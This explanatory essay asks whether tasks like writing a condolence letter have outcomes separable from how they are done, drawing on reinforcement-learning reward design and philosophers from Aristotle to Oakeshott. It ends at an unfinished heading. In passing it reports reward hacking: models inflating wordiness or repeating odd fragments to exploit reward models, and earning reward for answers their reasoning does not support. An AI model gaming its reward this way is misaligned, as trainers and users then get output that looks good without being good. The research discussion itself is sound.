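# Tasks where the manner of performance is itself the result

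## What does it mean for the manner of a task to be its result?

Tasks differ in whether we can define success without specifying how the work should be done. The difference matters because developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by scoring their responses and making the high-scoring kind more frequent. For some tasks, a short program can compute the score. For others, including much writing, tutoring, counselling and ordinary conversation, people disagree about whether there is anything to score apart from how the task is done.

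Suppose one person asks an assistant to put four hundred surnames in alphabetical order, and another asks for a letter to comfort a friend whose father has just died. An inspector who saw none of the work could check the list by comparing the old version with the new one. If both contain the same names, each the same number of times, and the new version is in alphabetical order, the assistant has done the job. It makes no difference whether the assistant compared the names pair by pair or sorted two halves of the list separately and then merged them.

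The inspector can confirm that the letter exists, fits on a page, spells the father's name correctly and reached the friend. A letter could pass all of these checks and still be dreadful. To find out whether it is any good, the inspector has to read it and ask whether it hurries the friend towards feeling better or dwells too long on the writer's own losses. Those questions are about how the writer tried to comfort the friend. The inspector could instead telephone the friend a week later and ask how they feel, which looks like a separate result. But the friend may feel better because the funeral is over, and a fine letter may reach someone whom nothing could console. People can also dispute whether the letter's purpose was to change how the friend felt later, and similar disputes arise over tutoring and counselling.

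### Outcome, manner and independent outcome

An *outcome* is the state of affairs a task leaves behind, described without mentioning how anyone reached it. *Manner* is how someone carries out the task, including wording, order, tone, timing and what they leave unsaid. An *independent outcome* is one that people can describe and check without using the standards they use to judge the performance. Writing the letter leaves behind a page of words, but it may have no independent outcome, because no description of that page seems to mark it as a success without saying how well the writer wrote it.

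This suggests a test. We can describe what success at the task requires, remove every word that people use to praise or fault the performance, and see whether the remaining description still separates success from failure. Programmers praise a sorting procedure as fast, elegant or memory-efficient. Without those words, the description still requires the names to be in the right order. If we remove "tactful", "warm", "glib" and "mawkish" from a description of a good condolence letter, what remains is a page of prose addressed to a bereaved person, which fits the worst letter as well as the best.

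A word of praise in a statement of success counts against independence only when it cannot be replaced without losing meaning. Most statements of success in arithmetic contain "correct", which is a word of praise, but a phrase such as "equal to 77" can replace it with no loss. Many tasks also have a mixed result. A client may want a computer program that passes certain tests and that the next engineer will find pleasant to read. The first requirement has an independent outcome, whether or not the second does.

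When a task fails the test, its manner is *constitutive* of success, meaning that it is part of achieving the end and not a cause of it. Choosing the right memory of the father is part of what makes the letter good, whereas comparing names causes a list to become sorted, and some other cause would have done as well. An earlier version of this idea is Aristotle's distinction between making and doing.

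*UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives an almost literal definition of an independent outcome. A task fit for training has a starting state E₀, a reference completion state E\* and a verifier R, a program that inspects the state of the environment, such that R(E₀) = 0 and R(E\*) = 1. R does not check the clicks that led from one state to the other. A verifier can satisfy both equations and still be a bad check, so a further stage tests whether it captures the instruction or merely agrees with the reference. An independent outcome can therefore be badly specified, and the remedy is a better specification. For the letter, E₀ is simply the absence of a letter and E\* could be any good letter, but R is hard to write because it would have to accept the other good letters and reject the bad ones.

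### Three ideas that resemble it

Trainers can score a language model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its answer. This practice, called process supervision, may look like scoring manner. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, while a process reward is the sum of scores for the intermediate steps, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the term "outcome reward model" to a 2022 paper that compared such models with ones that grade the reasoning so far.

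The best-known experiment came a year later, when OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that rewarding each correct step, known as process supervision, had worked better than rewarding only the correct final answer. To compare the two, the researchers generated many solutions to each problem in a mathematics test set, selected the solution each scoring model rated highest, and counted how often it reached the right final answer. In the accompanying paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the scoring models rated 500 solutions per problem, and process supervision did better at every quantity of training data. This may be partly because checking only final answers lets through solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

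Throughout, steps were scored as progress towards an answer that the researchers could state without mentioning the steps. Some later methods make this dependence on the answer explicit. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one, Math-Shepherd, that replaces human labels for each step with estimates from repeated sampling, so that a step's score still depends on the final answer.

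OpenAI's second reason for process supervision was that it trains a model to reason in ways people endorse. Someone who wants this for its own sake cares about the manner of reasoning, but the mathematics problem still has an answer that is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of the reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) studies the resulting gap, in which models can earn the reward for a correct answer that their written reasoning does not support. This gap can exist only where the answer can be described separately from the reasoning, and according to the study's discussion of its limits, the failure may not take the same form in creative writing.

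Early advocates also recommended process supervision for long-range forecasts and policy decisions, where results come too late to train on. These tasks are hard to verify, but they too have a result separate from how they are performed. A forecast about 2040 will turn out true or false in 2040. A strategy memo that nobody can assess today will be much easier to assess in six months, when its predictions can be checked.

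Mathematics has the same feature. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that without the answer key, checking an answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving the problem, even though the problem and the solution together fully determine whether the solution is correct. With the key, the check is trivial. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* makes a similar point about code, which is tedious to check by reading but quick to check with good tests. Checking is hard in each case because the checker lacks access to something, such as a key, a set of tests, or the future. It is hard to say what the checker of the letter lacks. A wiser reader would help, but would still have to read the letter and judge how it was written.

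Having many equally good answers does not distinguish the letter from tasks with an independent outcome, because those tasks can have many good answers too. Lambert contrasts two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish, where it is unclear which is better or how one would tell, with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a clear right answer. Writing a program to compute the Fibonacci numbers has many right answers, and all of them will pass the same few tests. Lambert recalls that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was originally going to be named after "ground truth" rewards, a name that fits badly where a checking function can approve many solutions and no single true answer exists.

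Current writing on AI training often uses "non-verifiable" for everything that a program cannot check, which covers several different situations. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) states that open-ended writing has no programmatic verifier of the kind available for mathematics and code. This leaves open whether a better program would have anything to find. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring by written criteria, suggests that writing tasks may be difficult either because quality is inherently subjective or because a request imposes many requirements at once. Under the second explanation, a request with twenty requirements could still have an independent outcome, made up of twenty parts.

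A task whose manner is its result can also be confused with a task that has a separate outcome and limits on the means. An employer might ask an assistant to sort a list of surnames without sending them to an outside service, or a client might want a lawyer to win a case without misleading the court. The manner matters a great deal in these tasks, but the outcome can be judged separately. "The list is sorted, but the names have leaked" clearly reports a success and a breach. "The letter was a perfect comfort, though tactless from start to finish" needs explaining, and a likely explanation, that the friend had been longing for someone to be blunt, would mean the letter wasn't tactless after all. An assistant can also easily respect limits like these by doing nothing, since it leaks no names if it never opens the list. A tactful letter, however, requires someone to write it.

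### How training by reward works

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model produces responses, each response receives a score called the reward, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Lambert introduces the idea with a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many trials it learns to heat the room when it is cold. For a language model, the reward is usually one number for the whole response, and the methods differ mainly in where that number comes from.

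A *verifiable reward* comes from a fixed check run by a program called a verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under its present name. A response gets a set positive reward if the check finds it correct and nothing otherwise. In one of Lambert's examples, a model has to add up the primes below 20. A program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77, "regardless of how the model arrived at it". For code, the program runs tests. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of such training, summarizes the approach as "check the destination, skip the path", which means rewarding the outcome and ignoring the manner. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) goes further and says that verifiable rewards eliminate subjectivity.

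Other requests offer no number to compare. Asked to explain opportunity cost, a model may do so more or less clearly and completely, and the usual way to score the explanation is a *reward model* trained on preferences. People compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. Developers then fit a second model that gives each response a score r, chosen so that the probability of someone preferring the first response to the second is

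1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Raters are equally likely to choose either of two responses with equal scores, and they have about an 88 percent chance of choosing one that leads by two points. Only the differences between scores are informative, and they reflect which responses the raters tended to choose.

Developers can also skip the fitting and use a *judge model*, an existing language model that scores or compares responses under written instructions. These instructions often include a *rubric*, a list of criteria, sometimes with weights. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its criteria include that the response contains exactly five artefacts and that it conveys a sense of intrigue and mystery. The rubric tags both as hard rules, but only the first passes the test for an independent outcome,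 because anyone can count the artefacts without judging whether the writing is good, while saying that it conveys "a sense of intrigue" already praises the writing.

A reward, whatever its source, is normally a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what the trainers want. *Reward hacking* is raising the reward without doing better at what it was meant to measure. Lambert describes models that drift into wordy, confident-sounding answers, and others that repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Programmatic checks can't be flattered, as Verma notes, but they can check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Verma could diagnose that failure because accuracy was measured separately from the reward. It is less obvious what separate measure could be used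 for the letter of condolence.

### Comparing responses within a group

A reward of 0.7 means little until one knows what other attempts at the same request would have earned. An older method trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times (64 times in the original experiments), and the training program compares each answer with the rest of its group:

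advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a sum four times and an answer key gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, as in Verma's example. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Now suppose the model writes four letters of condolence and a judge model scores them 8, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are the same.

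| Attempt | Reward for a sum, from an answer key | Reward for a letter, from a judge model | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 8 | +1 |

The update then makes the text of attempts A and D more likely and the text of B and C less likely, and a cap limits how far a single step can move the model. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the size of the advantages depends on the convention used to compute the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four would turn each 1 in the last column into roughly 0.87.

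Some researchers have proposed not dividing by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Lambert points out that without the division, a hard question on which only one or two attempts succeed would count for less, even though it may be the most valuable one to learn from.

Under the formula, a group whose members all receive the same reward has no spread, so the model learns nothing from it. Verma's first run stayed at a reward of zero for 156 steps because every attempt failed. Likewise, if a judge model gives four quite different letters the same score of 7, their differences, including those in manner, have no effect on training.

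The advantages also depend only on how each letter's score compares with the others. Four bad letters scored 3, 1, 1 and 3 would produce the same advantages as the four above, and the update would push the model just as strongly towards the two higher-scoring ones.

In the basic form of the method, every word of a response also receives the same advantage. When a sum matches the answer key, the update reinforces the response's tone and layout along with its arithmetic, even though the check did not examine them. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant for process supervision, in which each word's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the reasoning steps that end at or after it. This assigns credit more precisely within the response, but it still requires a source of scores for the steps.

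The arithmetic is therefore the same whether or not a task has an independent outcome. A 1 in the table's second column stands for a fact about the primes below 20 that is true whether or not anyone scores it. An 8 in the third column may stand for a comparable fact about the letter, or only for the judge model's tendency to rate letters of that sort highly. Which it is depends on whether some tasks really have no independent outcome or just have outcomes nobody has yet described, and on what the reward for such a task measures.

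## Why have philosophers held that some activities have no end beyond doing them well?

The claim that an activity has no end beyond doing it well can be about success, meaning that nobody can say what succeeding would be without using the standards for judging the performance. It can also be about value, meaning that people have reason to do the activity even if nothing further comes of it. Either claim can be true without the other. Someone may climb a hill purely for love of climbing, and a person with a map can still check whether they reached the top. A secretary may write letters of condolence only for the wages, and the letters will still need tact. Only the claim about success implies that a task lacks an independent outcome, and several well-known arguments that seem to support it actually support the claim about value.

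### Aristotle on making and doing

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, begins by dividing ends into two kinds. Some are products that exist apart from the work, as a ship exists apart from shipbuilding, and others are simply activities. In Book VI Aristotle builds an argument on this division:

1. Whoever makes something makes it for the sake of an end other than the making.
2. The thing made is an end only in relation to something else, such as the use someone has for it.
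3. Action has no end other than itself, because "good action itself is its end".
4. Therefore acting is not a kind of making, and practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live, is not a craft.

Most of the dispute is over the third step. Aristotle argued in Book I that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would never stop and all desire would be empty. This argument about value gives a reason to think something is worth choosing for itself, but that could be pleasure, for example, rather than acting well.

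Aristotle's remark about deliberate mistakes comes closer to succeeding. He notes that in a craft, someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who errs unwillingly, while in practical wisdom the reverse is true. A joiner who builds a wobbly table to show apprentices what to avoid is still a good joiner, but a mourner who is cruel at a funeral on purpose is no better at kindness than one who blunders. The joiner's skill is the ability to produce a certain result, which the joiner keeps even when choosing not to use it, whereas kindness includes choosing to act kindly.

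In Book II, Aristotle adds that a well-made object has its goodness in itself, whereas an act is justly done only if the agent knows what they are doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a settled character. His "doing" therefore includes motive as well as manner, in the sense of wording, order, tone and timing. If someone who felt nothing wrote a tactful letter of condolence, Aristotle could call the letter well made but deny that the writer had acted kindly.

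For tasks such as "act justly", this establishes a claim about success, since any description of success has to include "justly" or a similar word. Whether it also applies to "write a letter" depends on whether writing a letter is an action in Aristotle's sense or the making of a text.

### Activities complete at every moment

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle bases an argument on verb tenses. People who are building a house have not yet built it, but people who are seeing something have already seen it. He calls processes like building movements, and also lists slimming, learning, walking and being cured among them. He calls those like seeing actualities, and includes understanding, thinking, living well and being happy. A process directed at something beyond itself has to stop at some point, as slimming does. Living well has no such stopping point, so its end must be present in it throughout.

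Burnyeat (2022), in *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, describes this passage as "in (but not of)" the *Metaphysics*, which is a reason to be cautious about treating it as the key to the rest of the work. A larger difficulty is that the tense test does not pick out tasks without an independent outcome. A sentry guarding a gate has, at every moment, already guarded it, so guarding looks like an actuality. Yet the commander can check the result by finding out whether anyone got through. Writing a letter is unfinished until the last line, so it is a movement, whether or not its success can be described separately. Aristotle also counts learning and being cured as movements, so the passage does not support the claim that tutoring or counselling has no end beyond itself.

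The test sorts activities by how they occupy time. It explains why someone might value seeing or thinking without waiting for a result.

### Means that are part of the end

Aristotle says that people choose pleasure and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. This is puzzling if "for the sake of" always means "in order to cause". J. L. Ackrill's "Aristotle on *Eudaimonia*" (1974) offers a solution, using golf as an example. A golfer buys a club in order to play, and the purchase is over before the game begins. A golfer also putts for the sake of playing golf, but putting is part of playing. Similarly, a round of golf can be part of a good holiday without causing the holiday. On Ackrill's reading, virtuous activity is part of happiness as putting is part of golf, so people can choose it both for itself and for the sake of happiness.

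The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood drew a similar distinction between means and parts in *The Meaning of Craft*, an extract from *The Principles of Art* (1938). Means, in the strict sense, are actions that people pass through and leave behind when they reach the end. A part is also indispensable to its whole, but it exists when the whole does.

For the letter of condolence, the stamp is a causal means, since a courier would have done as well and nobody needs the stamp once the letter has arrived. A sentence recalling how the friend's father taught the neighbours' children to fish is a constitutive means, because it is part of the consolation. If the writer replaces it with a sentence about the father's career, the friend receives a different consolation, perhaps a better one.

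Scholars still dispute whether Ackrill was right about Aristotle, because in some passages Aristotle seems to identify happiness with contemplation alone. The difference between causing an end and being part of it does not depend on the answer.

### Collingwood on art and craft

Collingwood wanted to show that art is not a craft, and listed six marks of craft. They include a distinction between means and end, a distinction between planning and execution, and a raw material that the work turns into a finished product. The maker must also know the result beforehand, and precisely. Someone who sets out to make a table "somewhere between two by four feet and three by six" is, for Collingwood, no craftsman. The argument against art as craft then runs:

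1. In a craft, the maker knows what the result is to be before starting, and chooses means to suit it.
2. People who express an emotion do not know what the emotion is until they have expressed it.
3. So the end of expression is "not something foreseen and preconceived", and nobody can choose means to suit it.
4. Art proper is the expression of emotion.
5. Therefore art proper is not a craft.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* reconstructs a further argument that does not depend on the theory of emotion. A poem may come to a poet who never writes it down. The poet has no plan separate from the execution, because anyone with a complete plan of the poem would already have composed it. It is still a poem, so the features of craft cannot be what makes something art.

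Both arguments show that some ends cannot be known in advance, which is weaker than showing that they cannot be described independently. A detective does not know who committed the murder until the investigation is over, but "name the person who did it" describes success clearly from the first day. Wills describes Collingwood as rejecting the view that art is a means to an "independently specifiable end". To support that rejection, Collingwood needs to show more than that the poet does not know the end in advance. The best available addition is that the poet can state the goal only as "make this feeling clear", and that nobody can tell whether a poem has done so without judging the poem.

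The lecture notes *R. G. Collingwood* raise an objection to this by asking how, without an independent criterion of success, even the artist could know that the expression had succeeded. Dilworth (2004), in *Artistic Expression as Interpretation*, presents a related dilemma. If the emotion stays the same while the artist expresses it, the artist has only discovered it and has created nothing. If the emotion changes, the finished work expresses a new emotion and not the one the artist began with. In the first case, the poem has the original feeling to match, even if nobody could have described that feeling beforehand. In the second, that standard is gone, and the objection in the lecture notes applies in full. A defender can reply that artists recognise the right line when they reach it, much as people recognise a word they have been trying to remember. But it is unclear whether the feeling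 was definite from the start, as the word was.

Collingwood thought the same work could be both craft and art proper. An opera, for example, can be art even though it needs a great deal of planning and technique. First Things' *Art, Craft, Expression* objects that architecture seems too functional to be art and too artistic to be craft. But if the distinction is between aspects of a work, a building can have both, and so can a letter that has to be tactful and fit on one page. The letter would count as art for Collingwood, who, as Dilworth points out, considered every utterance and gesture a work of art. Yet his argument supports a claim about the letter's success only if the writer is trying to express something, so it doesn't apply to someone who only wants a friend to stop crying.

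### Education without an aim

R. S. Peters, a British philosopher of education, gave a similar argument about teaching in "Must an Educator Have an Aim?" (1959) and developed it in an inaugural lecture in 1963. The word "aim" suggests a target, with teaching as the means of hitting it. Peters thought this picture misleading:

1. To call a process educative is already to say that it passes on something worthwhile in an acceptable way, just as to say that someone has reformed is already to say that they have improved.
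2. A supposed aim of education, such as self-realisation, therefore spells out what makes the process worthwhile. It does not name a later state that the process brings about.
3. When educators disagree about such aims, they mostly disagree about how to treat pupils, for example whether to instruct them or let them find things out.
4. Therefore educators need principles of procedure more than they need an aim.

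Lawrence Stenhouse, a British curriculum theorist, put the idea into practice. In the Humanities Curriculum Project, which he directed from 1967, pupils discussed controversial subjects such as war and the family. The project required teachers to chair the discussion neutrally and protect differences of view, but did not specify what opinions pupils should reach. In *An Introduction to Curriculum Research and Development* (1975), Stenhouse argued that when education in a subject succeeds, teachers cannot predict what students will do with it. A history teacher does not want thirty identical essays, for example, so a list of intended behaviours is the wrong specification.

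Peters's first step depends on the meaning of "education". It does not cover teaching somebody long division, as Peters accepted in separating education from training, and a parent who hires a tutor may want only the long division. The argument establishes a claim about success in whatever the loaded word covers, but not whether it covers a particular lesson. Stenhouse's argument has the same gap as Collingwood's. A chess coach cannot predict the moves that a good pupil will find, but can still count the pupil's wins. To close the gap, Stenhouse would have to show that a good history essay, unlike a won game, can be identified only by the standards of historical writing.

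### Oakeshott on conversation

Michael Oakeshott, an English political philosopher and an admirer of *The Principles of Art*, made the claim for conversation in "The Voice of Poetry in the Conversation of Mankind" (1959). The website Conversational Leadership reproduces the best-known passage, which denies that conversation is "an enterprise designed to yield an extrinsic profit" and calls it "an unrehearsed intellectual adventure". There is no arbiter, and nobody minds what becomes of the thoughts once they have played their part. Set out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

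1. An inquiry aims at finding something out, and a contest aims at a winner.
2. A conversation may include stretches of inquiry or argument, but neither aim governs the whole, and the speakers may differ without disagreeing.
3. People can converse well and come away with no finding and no winner.
4. Therefore the point of conversation is in the conversing.

Oakeshott was describing an ideal, which he used as an image of how science, practical life and poetry relate to one another in a civilisation. Much ordinary talk has a practical purpose, such as settling who will collect the children. Oakeshott could answer that such talk is not conversation in the relevant sense, but that makes his conclusion partly a matter of definition. The remaining claim is mainly about value, that talk can be worth having even if it produces no result. The third step does bear on success, since it rules out two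 obvious candidates for an independent outcome, but it leaves others, such as the speakers wanting to talk again.

Oakeshott compares conversation to gambling, where he says the significance lies in the wagering and not in winning or losing. The comparison is imperfect, because a wager has a result that anyone can check, and people who did not care at all about winning would hardly be gambling.

### Games and permitted means

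Bernard Suits analysed this structure in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue about games. He summed up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four elements. The players pursue a goal that people can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting the ball into the hole in golf. They use means that the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in. The players accept the rules because doing so makes the game possible.

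An end can therefore be definite and still count only if the player reaches it in the right way. A golfer who drops the ball into the hole by hand has not holed out. This differs from a separate limit on means, such as a ban on leaking the names while sorting a list, because breaking the ban still leaves the list sorted.

Aristotle held that people who reach the right decision through false reasoning have not deliberated well, because good deliberation requires the right end, the right manner and the right time.

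Games show that manner can be part of success without making success a matter of judgement. The rules of golf specify in neutral terms how the ball must be moved, so a referee can check that the golfer used a club, and count the strokes, without judging the swing. Even if manner is constitutive of a task, then, the task may still have an outcome that can be checked independently. To show that it has none, an argument must also establish that only the standards of good performance can identify the required manner. That seems true of "tactfully", but it is not true of "with a club".

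### Dewey's denial of the break

John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought that philosophers had separated means and ends too sharply. In *Democracy and Education* (1916), he considers a man shooting at a rabbit. If the man wants the rabbit, he wants to eat it or show it off as proof of his marksmanship, so his end is doing something with the rabbit, not the rabbit itself. Every end, once reached, becomes a means to further activity. People also revise their ends as they work. A carpenter finds a knot in the wood and changes the design, which makes Collingwood's craftsman, who has a precise table in mind from the start, seem unrealistic.

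Dewey's objection damages any theory that divides activities into those with fixed external ends and those with none. But an inspector can still check that the revised table is the right height and stands level without asking how well the carpenter worked. The objection doesn't affect this test, because the test uses the description of success that applies when the work stops, however late the carpenter arrived at it.

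In *Art as Experience* (1934), Dewey draws a distinction much like Ackrill's, between means that remain outside what they accomplish and means that become part of it, as bricks become part of a house and colours part of a painting. Dewey also said, four decades before Peters, that education has no end beyond itself, by which he meant that growth leads only to more growth. A teacher could accept this and still test whether a pupil had learned to read.

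### The appeal to experience

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their consequences alone, may say that people value these activities only for the experiences they produce, since nobody would bother with conversation if it were always tedious. On this view, the friend's relief was the end, and the letter was a causal means to it.

One reply is that the consequentialist confuses a reason for doing something with the standard for having done it. Many people play chess only because they enjoy it, but whether they win depends on checkmate, not on how much they enjoyed the game. Similarly, the consequentialist may be entirely right about why a tactful letter is worth writing without explaining what makes it tactful.

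A consequentialist can propose changing the standard so that a letter counts as good exactly when it produces the right experience. Anything else that produced the experience would then be just as good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Collingwood objected to treating the artist as "a purveyor of drugs" and gave the parallel case of religious art. A fine twelfth-century crucifix may fill a believer with awe, but so may a piece of kitsch, which suggests that the awe and the artistic merit are separate achievements. The encyclopedia adds that for some people only the fine crucifix may work. Even then, the fine workmanship would still be a cause of the awe, though an especially reliable one.

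The constitutive view has a stronger answer where the experience depends on the performance. Part of what consoles the friend may be knowing that someone took trouble to find the right words. A pill could lift the friend's mood but could not give them that knowledge, because no one would have taken the trouble. Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), draws on the same intuition. Many people would refuse to plug into a machine that gave them the experience of writing a great novel, because they want to write one. A convinced hedonist will say that they are mistaken about what is worth wanting, but even if the hedonist is right, they would still need a description of a good letter.

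### One activity, two descriptions

Ackrill raised the hardest problem for Aristotle in another paper, "Aristotle on Action" (1978). Suppose a just man pays off a debt by mending his neighbour's fence. Mending a fence is a making, with a sound fence as its product, while acting justly is a doing, with no end beyond itself. The man mends the fence and acts justly in a single act. Aristotle says that making and doing are different in kind and that neither includes the other, so it is hard to see which of them this act was.

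The best reply treats making and doing as two ways of describing what someone does, rather than as two sets of activities. The afternoon's work succeeded as a repair if the fence stands, and as an act of justice if the man gave his neighbour what he owed, in the way and for the reasons that a just person would. A sound fence does not show that he acted justly, because he might have mended it to humiliate the neighbour.

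The reply preserves the distinction, but it means that whether a task has an independent outcome depends on how the task is described. Writing a letter of condolence has one if the request was to get a page with the father's name spelled correctly into Thursday's post, but may not if the request was to console a friend. People who ask for such letters seldom say which description they mean, and most of them would be disappointed by a writer who satisfied only the first.

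## Can manner always be redescribed as an outcome, and what would that change for a reward?

Whether a task has an independent outcome depends partly on how people describe it. An objector could say that someone who wants a tactful letter wants an outcome in which the friend has received a tactful letter. The same restatement seems to work for any preference about how someone does something, since "they did it that way" is true or false afterwards. Defining an outcome as something described without mentioning how anyone reached it excludes such descriptions, but the objector can call that a mere stipulation. If the restatement always works, manner is one more kind of outcome, and a reward for tact should differ from a reward for a sorted list only in its details.

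Moral philosophers and reinforcement learning researchers have both studied how far manner can be redescribed as an outcome. Much of it can be, but the redescription gives trainers nothing new to check.

### Consequentializing

Philosophers *consequentialize* a moral theory that seems opposed to consequentialism by restating it as a theory about which consequences are best. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take the features of an action that are relevant under the theory and "build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, the new version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible theory can be restated this way and still give the same verdicts about which acts are right.

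The recipe depends on a broad idea of an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually count everything that would be the case if someone performed an act as part of its outcome, including the act itself. Someone's aim can then be just the act, as when they run "merely with the aim of running".

Some cases are harder to redescribe as outcomes. Most people think that Abe should not break a promise even if doing so would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But if every broken promise is equally bad, one is better than two, so Abe should break his. Consequentializers reply that Abe should rank outcomes from his own position, giving his own broken promise more weight than other people's. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder 2017) gives an extreme version, which turns an absolute ban on lying into an instruction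 that each person treat her own lies as infinitely bad.

Brown shows that the recipe has limits. He defines consequentialism as the view that one complete ranking of possible worlds settles every choice, with the right acts being those that lead to the highest-ranked world available. He then proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

- What is right does not depend on who is choosing.
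- Every choice includes at least one right option.
- If one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the second is wrong whenever the first is available.

A rule that accepts whatever is good enough can break the last condition. Suppose an editor accepts any draft that scores at least 80 percent as high as the best draft submitted. In a batch scoring 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so the editor accepts the 120 and the 100 and rejects the 80. In a batch scoring 100, 80 and 60, the threshold is 80, so the editor accepts both the 100 and the 80. No fixed ranking of drafts gives both results, because the editor accepts the 100 in both batches but the 80 only in the second.

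But few preferences about manner are like the editor's rule. A reader who prefers the more tactful letter in every batch can put all the letters in one order, and restating the preference as an outcome preserves that order. Brown's limits therefore do little to support the view that manner cannot be restated as an outcome.

A better reply is that restating manner as an outcome need not explain what makes an act right. Brown requires only that the two versions agree about which acts are right. The encyclopedia traces one complaint to E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross, who argued that if broken promises are bad, this is only because breaking a promise is wrong. Similarly, "the friend has received a tactful letter" is a good outcome because the letter is tactful, and checking whether it has happened means judging the letter's tact.

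Dreier himself later argued that a theory and its restated version are two notations for one view, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. If so, restating tact as an outcome doesn't provide a way to measure it. The encyclopedia points out that one can also restate theories in the other direction, and "Kantianize" a theory by saying that an act respects humanity exactly when it is right according to the theory. By the same method, sorting a list becomes "treating the list in the manner that leaves it in order", but this doesn't show that sorting is all manner.

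### Adding the history to the state

In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, an agent is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. The reward is *Markov* if it depends only on that latest step and not on anything earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey with rewards of this kind. They considered three ways of specifying a task:

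- a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state;
- a ranking of policies;
- a ranking of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions, which lets the designer say how the agent should reach a goal as well as what the goal is.

For each of these, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position.

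A letter that mentions the friend's father twice shows why. The writer may call him "Tom" both times or "your father" both times, but should not switch. Suppose the state records only which mention the writer has reached, and let b(Tom) and b(father) be the rewards for the two choices at the second mention. The reward for the first mention is the same whatever follows it, so:

1. "Tom, Tom" must beat "Tom, your father", which requires b(Tom) > b(father).
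2. "Your father, your father" must beat "your father, Tom", which requires b(father) > b(Tom).

They cannot both be true, so no such reward exists. Abel and colleagues give an example with nearly the same structure, in which an agent must choose different actions in two states.

Such failures are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They warn that this trend may not hold in other environments. Still, it suggests that a suitable reward may be less likely to exist for letters of condolence, because good ones can be very different from each other.

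The remedy is to record more in the state. If the second state also records which name the writer used first, a reward of 1 for using it again solves the problem. A *reward machine* keeps this kind of record in a small memory alongside the environment. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a miner who must find equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, and then reach a marketplace. The reward is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The memory records what the miner found, since the miner's position in the marketplace does not show it. It needs to hold only enough information to compute the reward.

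In the limit, the state can include the whole history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show that this makes the restatement trivial for anyone whose preferences over histories satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. Such preferences have a utility function u, and the reward for adding a step t to a history h can simply be the change in utility:

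r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Suppose a letter's first paragraph raises its utility u from 0 to 3, the second raises it to 7, and a glib third paragraph lowers it to 5. The rewards are 3, 4 and −2, which sum to 5, the utility of the finished letter. But someone has to supply u for every possible history, including half-finished letters, and computing the reward may require remembering the whole history. Abel and colleagues studied Markov rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that it is unclear whether an agent could learn from rewards on all of them.

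The completeness axiom requires a person either to prefer one of any two histories or to be indifferent between them. A reader may be unable to rank a funny letter against a solemn one, and may still be unable to after the writer slightly improves the funny one. That reader is not indifferent, since a slight improvement would break a tie. A reward gives each letter a number, and any two numbers are either equal or in order, so it cannot represent this reader's view.

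### Why the restatement is automatic for language models

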